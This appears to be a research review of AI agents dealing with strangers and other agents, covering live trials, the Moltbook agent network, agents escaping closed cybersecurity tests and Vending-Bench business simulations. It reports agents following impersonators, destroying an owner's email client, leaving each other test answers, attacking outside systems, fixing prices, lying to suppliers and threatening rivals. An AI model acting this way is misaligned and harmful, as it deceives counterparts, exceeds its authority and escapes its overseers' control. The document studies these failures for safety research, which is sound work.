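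The best-known case began when a non-owner asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then mentioned on a public channel that a secret existed. She then asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. After she approved this twice, Ash wiped its own email client, and its owner had to set it up again by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Ash had damaged its owner's property to help a stranger, without deleting the email she wanted gone.

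Another researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash detected the impersonation because the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

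One failure also involved other agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in certain ways. On one of them, Ash emailed another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also sent the link to a fellow agent and explained the rules without being told to. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence a second agent without deceiving it directly.

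### Refusals and warnings

The same agents resisted other attacks. Ash rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and more than 14 variants of a trick using fake administrator tags. The website *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) suggests that agents can resist when a threat is "sufficiently legible". This fits the cases here, since the attacks Ash rejected were easy to recognize, whereas the request for the list of emails looked like a request for technical help.

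Doug and Mira, two agents with the same owner, also shared information about a stranger. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their emails, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug saw that the researcher had asked them both and warned Mira, which said it would stop complying. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it later.

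Agreement between agents can also make a weak check look strong. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe this. They then confirmed their judgment by asking the Discord account, and congratulated each other on their caution. If the story had been true, the impostor would have controlled that account.

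### What the trial can establish

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist, which takes only one example of each. They did not estimate how often the failures occur or document every unsuccessful attack, so their ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour do not mean that the agents failed ten times out of sixteen. Ash appears in half of the cases, but researchers also tested it most, so the cases do not show that its model, Kimi K2.5, is less safe than Claude.

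Even a count of attempts would be hard to interpret, because the failure rate can depend as much on the researcher's persistence as on the agent's weakness. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Ash refused to follow the constitution's holidays about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them, sometimes using Ash's own explanations, until it complied with all of them.

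Another limitation is that people initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents could act on a schedule but rarely did so unless their owners told them to. One owner shut down an agent because it seemed stuck in an endless conversation with another agent, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers deliberately set up such a loop, the agents stopped by themselves after about an hour. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left alone. This matters less for how agents behave with strangers, because a stranger who writes to an agent is also a person prompting it to act.

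The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents are not meant to be shared by several people and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers had also removed the default restrictions on tools. A carefully configured agent would probably have avoided some of the failures. Ash might have kept its email client if the client had had a delete button, and putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions would have made the impersonation harder.

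But an owner who keeps strangers out of the chat still has to accept email from them. One researcher disabled an agent's email server by sending ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. An agent that buys coffee on the web cannot avoid untrusted parties, because its job is to deal with them. Shapira and colleagues also doubt that better engineering can remove every weakness, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text.

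Despite these limits, the trial shows that agents of this kind do not reliably put their owners first. It also identifies specific weaknesses that developers can test for in other systems, such as suspicion that does not carry over from one channel to the next.

### An agent that kept a shop

Anthropic's employees had already spent months testing Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It found suppliers, set prices and took orders from staff. In the first phase, in 2025, employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money overall.

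According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second phase went much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

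Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. A second agent offers little protection against persuasive strangers if it accepts the same arguments as the first.

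Staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius believed this and announced that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive.

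Profits did improve, but it is hard to say why, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and the customers changed too. Anthropic says it helped that employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. An agent can therefore look more robust because the people around it have lost interest in testing it. Anthropic later handed Claudius over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were still interested in testing it and found new ways to get free products.

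### Agents that work in public

Claudius's customers knew they were dealing with an experiment, but agents in the AI Village can encounter people who never agreed to take part. Each agent has a computer, an email account and internet access, and anyone can watch it work. In 2025, the organisers gave 19 models a series of goals, such as raising money for charity.

Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents promoting a poverty project and a game tried to send about 300 emails to outsiders. Most contained false claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up the other addresses. Later, the organisers asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and some sent thank-you notes to strangers. The programmer Simon Willison published one that GPT-5.2 sent to The Carpentries, a group that teaches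 research computing. The note assured the recipients that they did not need to reply. Some people regarded such messages as spam, and the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages. A test with willing participants is likely to miss the problem of agents contacting people who don't want to hear from them.

In March 2026, the organisers asked the Village's agents to contact agents outside it. Over five days, the Village's agents held live conversations with more than 15 outside agents, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). They found at least 96 agents in public registries, but only about 30% had a working address. One outside agent analysed the Village's activity records, and another helped submit a comment to a US government agency after the Village's agents had tried and failed.

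These friendly encounters are weak evidence about strangers in general, because agents that list themselves in a registry are looking for contact. The record is also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, and the agents repeatedly reported that they had opened discussions that turned out not to exist.

An encounter in August 2026 went worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was trading play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and borrowed 5,000 units from another user. It staked the money on a tennis player, partly because it wrongly believed he had won two major titles. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by the outside viewer floomf2653 from the Village's recordings, describes what followed. At first, Opus 4.6 considered selling its bets at a loss to repay the loan. Then someone broke into its account and sent most of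 its money away. GLM-5.2, an agent responsible for the agents' well-being, warned the group that the people asking for repayment were running a coordinated "pressure campaign". Opus 4.6 wrote a note in its memory to ignore all such pressure. The next day it said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists a post whose title confirms the loan, the bet and the refusal. The viewer's explanation, that GLM-5.2's warning led the agents to see the debt as an attack, fits the order of events, but the break-in alone might have had the same effect. Either way, the case shows the harm in treating every counterpart as an adversary. After one real attack, the agents treated the creditor, and even people who offered help with the repayment, like the thief.

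### Trading and negotiating for real people

An agent that trades for someone can also fail without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

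Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

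The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. A café chain might likewise be satisfied with a buying agent that regularly overpays.

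This trial gives stronger evidence of causation than the others because Anthropic assigned the models at random. But it gives weaker evidence about how agents behave with strangers, since every agent was a Claude model, the participants were colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

A larger trial took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in California. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes 239 personal agents that answered questions, booked events and negotiated with one another to arrange introductions. The agents held 11,593 negotiations, most of which ended within two exchanges. The system proposed 572 introductions to the people concerned, who took up 147, or about a quarter. This suggests that people's approval was a useful check.

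The trial did not always include that check. Residents also created 82 AI personas with written values, and these personas allocated a $10,000 community fund among 35 proposals without their owners confirming the final allocation. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, and another had to correct a vote. Some personal agents invented facts about the people they represented. The agents also used up a shared supply of computing credits, although each was only serving its own user. The organisers had no comparison group, but next time they plan to compare decisions led by people, decisions that agents make and people confirm, and a mixture of the two.

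### Why these trials are hard to repeat

A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, and few would have included a missing delete button or a law about onions. Manifold charges 10 units of play money to send a message, so people who wrote to Opus 4.6 to demand repayment also had to send it money. Three Village agents later drafted an article that described these payments as the community generously restoring Opus 4.6's balance. A designer who didn't know about the fee would not think to test for that misunderstanding.

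The same details make live trials hard to repeat. In 2025, the Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity. A year later, more capable agents worked towards the same goal for a similar number of hours and raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to people's waning interest. An AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty after the first trial, so the second could not recreate the same conditions. People could also no longer join the agents' chat, and the agents aimed most of their publicity at other AI systems.

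The agents also change. The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a habit may come from the model or from something that happened to that copy months earlier. Project Deal avoided this problem by running four markets in parallel, which was possible only because people took no part once the haggling began. A trial in which twenty researchers meet an agent can't be repeated with the same researchers, because they would already know the agent.

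Other researchers can at least check the records. Shapira and colleagues published chat logs and session transcripts, and Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* announced the release of more than a year of the Village's data. Researchers could also rebuild a single episode, such as the impostor opening a new private channel, and run it hundreds of times with different models. That would measure how often the known failure occurs in that situation, but finding out how often strangers try it would still require evidence from outside the laboratory.

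## What has been observed on open platforms

Nobody selects the agents on an open platform, as the organisers of a live trial do, so every agent that joins may be a stranger to the rest. Much of the evidence about open platforms comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic-based communities, commenting on each other's posts and voting on them. In theory, people can only watch.

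The agents typically run on OpenClaw, the framework that *Agents of Chaos* also used. An owner describes the agent's personality in one file and installs another that Moltbook supplies. The agent then visits the site on a schedule, reads recent posts and decides whether to add anything.

Anyone could read the posts, comments, scores and profiles, but outsiders could not see an agent's private messages, its reasoning, what it did on its owner's computer after reading a post, or whether its owner had told it what to write.

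Even the public record has gaps. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that several studies use. The collection program requested the 50 newest posts every two minutes, so it could collect at most 36,000 a day. That was enough for a typical day in March or April, when agents made about 20,000 posts. On 9 February they made about 371,000, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that the program caught fewer than a tenth. The record of comments is even less complete. Only 23.8% of the posts that had comments according to the site have any in the archive.

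### Counting risky posts

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) collected 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and used a language model to classify them. The model labelled 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative, a category covering flattery, appeals to fear and false authority. Only 1.48% of all posts were malicious, containing content such as scams, harmful code or attempts to steal passwords. One malicious post offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through an unknown server, whose owner could have read everything an agent sent through it.

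Experts checked about 400 of the labels by hand. They disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. Because manipulation makes up 70% of the harmful posts, the 18.28% figure is much less reliable than the 1.48% figure, which a security expert reviewed separately. A few accounts also have a large effect on the total. Two accounts, probably under one operator, published 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. Those 7,179 posts are equal to about 17% of all the harmful posts.

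Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of posts and comments by 27,269 agents for patterns typical of attacks. Of the 15,915 matches, 61.5% were API injection, 31.9% were social engineering (manipulating the reader with a story or an argument), and 3.7% were prompt injection. Gautam and colleagues use a term similar to "API injection" for commands to a site's programming interface, such as one that casts a vote, and count them as prompt injection. If Zhang and colleagues mean the same thing, prompt injection in this broader sense was about twice as common as social engineering.

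Zhang and colleagues also consider social engineering the most effective kind of attack, because the four highest-scoring posts on the site all used it. The top one had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the dataset. But high scores are weak evidence that a post persuaded anyone, because another post they flagged describes a flaw in the voting system and includes code for sending 50 votes at once. Three of the four posts also came from accounts that Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identifies as part of a comment farm. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's main sample, nearly all of them on one day.

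Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, used a simpler method. They listed words that urge action, such as "use", "run", "should" and "steps", and found at least one in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. The closeness to 10a Labs' 18.28% is a coincidence, because the word list also catches harmless posts, such as one that says "you should use a strong password".

Manik and Wang also searched the replies for words such as "unsafe" and "risky". Posts that urged action drew a higher share of these corrective replies than other posts did. Agents may therefore warn each other about risky instructions, but the word lists cannot distinguish a warning from agreement. If one agent tells others to avoid a malicious download and another replies that the download is indeed unsafe, the method would record a risky instruction and a correction.

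| Source | Posts | What counted | Who or what decided | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | A language model | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 | Malicious content only | A language model, then an expert | 1.48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 | Any safety-related theme, including consciousness | Keywords | 28.7% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 | Language that urges action | A word list | 18.4% |
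| Gautam and colleagues | 2,615,098 | Prompt injection | Eleven text patterns | 0.35% |

These percentages can't confirm or contradict one another, because each measures something different. The samples also differ. The 10a Labs dataset covers 17 days, but on one of them, 9 February, agents made more posts than the whole dataset contains.

### Short exchanges

Agents on Moltbook seldom held conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that contact went both ways in only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted. Missing comments could have made this figure too low, since an archive may contain only one side of an exchange. But *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar 3.3% in 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. More than nine in ten agents that started discussions never returned to them.

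Moltbook agents also had little lasting influence on each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that neither feedback nor direct contact changed their behaviour much. But in Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues suspected that agents had adopted the norms of those around them. This may be because agents in Emergence World lived together for days and could help or harm each other, whereas a Moltbook agent reads whatever is new and leaves. Moltbook is therefore better evidence about first contacts than about relationships, and first contacts are mostly what a café chain's buying agent would have on the open web.

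### Who wrote the posts

Much of this content may not show how agents behave, because people wrote it or told their agents what to write. In the first days, a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Even without the flaw, one person could control hundreds of agents.

Li tried to estimate from the timing of posts how much people had influenced them. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person gives orders at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a low result means regular posting. Among agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced.

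Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including talk of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None of them began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this could be due to chance. If only 15.3% of agents are clearly autonomous, six agents picked at random would include none about 37% of the time.

Li also had no posts of known origin to check the timing method against, and 82% of the agents had posted too little to classify. Irregular gaps can have causes other than human influence. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap when the site is down, would score about 1.5 over 20 gaps and count as human-influenced unless the analyst removed the outage. A person's script that posts every hour would count as autonomous.

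Moltbook went offline after the security flaw came to light, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li uses this outage as the main test of the method, but says in one account that the irregular agents returned first and in another that the scheduled agents did.

It is also unclear whether activity on the site follows a daily rhythm. Zhang and colleagues saw peaks during American and European business hours, which suggests that people were prompting their agents, but Gautam and colleagues, with 78 days of data, found posts spread almost evenly around the clock. People may have been more involved in the first days, when the site was a novelty.

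People certainly had a large influence, though nobody can say which posts they wrote. 10a Labs replies that this does not affect its findings, because a malicious instruction is dangerous whether it comes from an agent or from a person using one. This is right for anyone who deploys an agent. A request for the café chain's buying agent to reveal its passwords is equally risky whoever wrote it, and some of the strangers the agent meets will be people using scripts.

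The reply does not hold for claims about what agents do by themselves. If a person wrote a manifesto against humanity, it is not evidence that the model behind the account is hostile. The same applies to good behaviour. The corrective replies that Manik and Wang report are evidence that agents restrain each other only if agents decided to write them.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

These studies mostly measure which instructions agents could have read, and they do not show how often agents obeyed them. 10a Labs did not try to measure this, and Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

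Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of responses to attacks as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. But an agent can write that it has done something without doing it, or run a command without mentioning it. One post on Moltbook offered a better test of compliance because it contained a hidden instruction to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and a username. Such a reply would show that the agent had followed the instruction.

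Some agents did reveal secrets. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) report finding passwords, recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets and API keys (codes that let a program use an online service) while removing personal information from their dataset. A leaked key can cause harm even if nobody asked for it, but finding one does not show that another agent tricked the agent that posted it.

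The clearest evidence of obedience comes from how agents respond to Moltbook's own instructions. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents fetch a checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes and work through it. The researchers used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes, then looked for shifts in agents' behavior. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. New posting limits also changed activity immediately, but this may not be obedience, because a server can reject extra posts.

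The result shows how heavily agents' behavior can depend on the sources their owners choose to trust. Anyone who took control of that one file could redirect thousands of agents without persuading them individually. The result does not show that agents obey any stranger who posts a command, because the owners had installed these instructions.

### Moltbook after the first weeks

Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that the founders were to join Meta's AI laboratory. Gautam and colleagues saw no change in the number of posts around that date. Activity had already settled at 12,000 to 35,000 posts a day, far below the February peak. Over the 78 days to mid-April, 64.1% of posts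 matched the patterns they used to identify cryptocurrency content, so much of the site's traffic was probably promotion.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), in a version revised in October, gives later totals of over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents, roughly an eighth of the 1.5 million agents the site had claimed in February. A competitor called The Collectives appeared the same month, according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), an AI-generated notice that gives no usage figures.

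Brach and colleagues conclude that Moltbook was mostly a "harmless slopocalypse", though they still see some unlikely but serious risks. When they trained a language model on Moltbook posts, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on a similar amount of Reddit content lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop did not depend on agents having written the text.

### Closed tests that were open

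Moltbook was open by design. In 2026, several tests that were supposed to be closed also turned out to be open.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. The institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, which affected real people and organisations (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) reports that some Mythos 5 agents also coordinated with agents in other runs.

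OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 contacted each other, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

A third case came to light in September. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that agents had used a nearly forgotten German wiki to leave each other messages, including answers to test questions. The independent researchers who found the messages believe the agents came from OpenAI's internal experiments, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

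The testers had chosen all the participants they knew about, but the agents found a way out of the test setting and also dealt with software maintainers, another company's systems and agents from other runs. Calling a setting closed therefore assumes something about what the agents can reach, and that assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. A system can also be opened from outside, as when a customer sends an agent to a company's service desk.

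A mistaken boundary also undermines the test's results. If no failures are observed, the upper bound this puts on the failure rate is valid only if the encounters are independent. If the agents can read each other's notes, one discovery may change what all of them do, and 300 encounters could provide little more evidence than one. Copies of a model already tend to make similar decisions, and contact adds to that tendency. Scores can also be too high, because an agent that copies an answer appears to have solved the problem itself.

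Contact may change how the agents behave as well as how they score. Anderson describes an OpenAI agent that cited its peers' actions in its written reasoning as grounds for continuing the attack. Testing one agent alone could not reveal that kind of influence. However, the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse such tasks. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the company's ordinary products would behave.

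### Which incidents become public

The number of publicly reported incidents depends on how hard people look for them and how willing they are to publish, as well as on what agents do. A developer that searches its records and publishes the results may therefore appear to have more dangerous agents than one that never looks.

The AI Security Institute's case is unusual because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. After the first alert, staff reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found unauthorised actions in about 8% of them. They reviewed this challenge because an agent had already misbehaved in it, so the rate in a challenge chosen at random would probably be lower.

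OpenAI's agents had been in contact with one another long before the attack drew attention to them. Fortune (2026) traces the origins of the breach to 7 May, more than two months before agents entered Hugging Face. Anderson adds that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without detecting it. If the agents had only exchanged notes, the public might not have heard of them.

Outside investigators can reduce this dependence on the developer, but only for the material they examine. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their review covers 26 June to 13 July and leaves out the first seven weeks after 7 May. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

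Selective reporting can also make agents look worse than they are. The news is unlikely to cover an agent that reaches the internet by mistake and stops, or the many thousands of OpenAI's agents that never joined the message board. Like the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, these incidents show that such behavior is possible but don't measure how common it is.

Some evidence disappears before anyone recognises it. The administrator of the German wiki thought the agents' pages were spam and was deleting about 100 a day. The researchers found the activity only because they were searching the internet for agents that used public websites to communicate.

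## Preparing agents for counterparts nobody can list in advance

Developers who cannot list an agent's future counterparts can still train it with many different ones. They assemble a pool of counterparts, such as sellers that bargain hard, misread dates or cheat. A training program picks one at random, lets the agent deal with it and scores the result. The program then adjusts the agent's model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and picks another counterpart. After many rounds, the developers test the agent with counterparts that were not used in training.

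This process raises the agent's average score over the pool, so the agent learns whatever suits the designers' mixture. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from an honest seller and loses 5 to a cheat. It can tell them apart only with a check that costs 0.2. These are the average results per seller for a buyer that trusts everyone and a buyer that checks everyone:

| Share of cheats | Trusts everyone | Checks everyone |
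|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A buyer trained in a pool where 2% of sellers cheat learns to trust sellers without checking them. In a market where 10% cheat, that buyer earns little more than half of what it would earn by checking, because the pool contained the right kinds of seller in the wrong proportions.

A pool can also leave out whole kinds of stranger. Designers who ask one language model to write a hundred sellers may get variations on a few ideas, just as 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same branch name. Once many agents have trained on similar pools, a dishonest seller has a reason to behave unlike anything in them.

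Varied training has still helped in experiments, as with the *Overcooked* agent that had learned several conventions, though that result came from a single kitchen.

Designers can find partners they would not have thought of by having a second program search for ones that make the agent fail. They add these partners to the training pool, retrain the agent and search again. Nine such rounds made a Go program harder to beat, but new attackers could still exploit it. The search also covers only the moves its designers allow, so a program that can only rewrite product descriptions can't discover that a fake invoice would fool the agent.

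The choice of training partners can have side effects too. Anderson describes several, with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Training | Possible side effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working for an agent that hands out subtasks | Agents defer to other agents, even when a group does something forbidden | OpenAI believes this played an important role in the Hugging Face attack |
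| Team tasks that reward each agent's contribution | Agents claim false credit or hide work from teammates | A prediction |
| Competing to make money | Agents exploit, threaten or collude with others | Tests of Claude models in a simulated market |

### The vending machine case

The simulated market is Vending-Bench, which the testing company Andon Labs built. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email and haggles with them, and some of them are frauds. It also manages its stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, as Futurism describes it, each competing agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can message and trade with each other.

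Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in these simulations the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

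Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared, and most of it did. Andon Labs found no more of the deception or the attempts to gain power over competitors, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether other agents might report it for collusion, but joined the scheme anyway and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

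Opus 4.8 was much easier to cheat. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 had also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The final balances depended heavily on how much reasoning the models did:

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
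| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The loss of the training probably does not explain the whole drop. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which Andon Labs suspects made it forget things. The gap of about $2,200 at the High setting is therefore a better estimate of the training's effect than the gap of about $7,900 at Max. Even the smaller gap may include unrelated failures, such as leaving the machine mostly empty.

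The case is also limited evidence of what caused the dishonesty. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in many ways besides this training, and Anthropic says only that the training contributed. The training combined business skills with resistance to adversaries, so removing it cannot establish which part led the model to lie. An agent that practises making money might learn to lie without meeting an adversary.

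### Later models

Twelve days after the report on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In further business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

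Fable 5's return to these tactics supports Anthropic's explanation if the company had restored some version of the removed training. If it had not, then other kinds of training can produce the same behaviour, and removing one kind does not reliably prevent it. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, in which another model tests it in many scenarios. Days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that it had set a Vending-Bench record with an average final balance of $11,182. The article also reported that it had invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broken 11 truces with other agents,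 compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A good result in an audit of one model at a time therefore did not predict honest dealing among competitors.

The simulation may also bring out worse behaviour than real work would. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's role in Anthropic's system cards, says that the Arena instructions for Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Agents could write to a management address, but in the Opus 5 test they received only an automatic reply. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify not paying customers. A model that believes its customers are simulated may treat real ones better, but developers cannot rely on that, because Claude models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

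### Robustness, honesty and willingness to stop

Training that rewards only an agent's final balance rewards dishonest or unfair defences as much as legitimate ones. A buying agent can avoid overpaying by inventing a quote from another distributor, and a selling agent can avoid paying false refund claims by ignoring every refund request, including the honest ones.

But an agent doesn't have to lie to avoid being cheated. It can compare real quotes, keep its top price to itself, check a supplier's record or walk away. In Andon Labs' Arena runs with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5. In six later runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and won, according to TechRepublic. Agents evidently didn't need to be dishonest to succeed in this market. Rewarding honest defences and penalising dishonest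 ones is difficult because a developer needs a way to tell them apart during training.

Adding another model to detect lies may not be enough. Anderson warns that if lying still earns high rewards, agents may learn to lie more subtly or collude to hide their lies from the model that grades them.

An agent's reasons for behaving well also matter. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company tentatively suggests that the model avoids misconduct that others are likely to detect. If so, its conduct with strangers would be worst where nobody is checking.

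Resistance to prompt injection is separate from honesty in business, so a single "robustness" score would hide differences in how models behave. Before Anthropic applied additional safeguards, Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection somewhat less well than Opus 4.7. This is consistent with the removed training having helped, though Anthropic does not make that connection. Opus 5 resisted these attacks better than Opus 4.8 but deceived its suppliers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model is the company's most robust so far on an external prompt-injection test. However, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to state low-harm falsehoods when instructed to.

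Anderson also worries that an agent trained to resist manipulation may keep pursuing its current goal and become harder to correct. Within a conversation, a stranger's "stop what you are doing" can look identical to the same message from the agent's principal. The agent is easy to sabotage if it obeys both messages and hard to control if it ignores both. Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by giving the principal a way to stop the agent that doesn't rely on the conversation, such as a switch that cuts off its access to tools.

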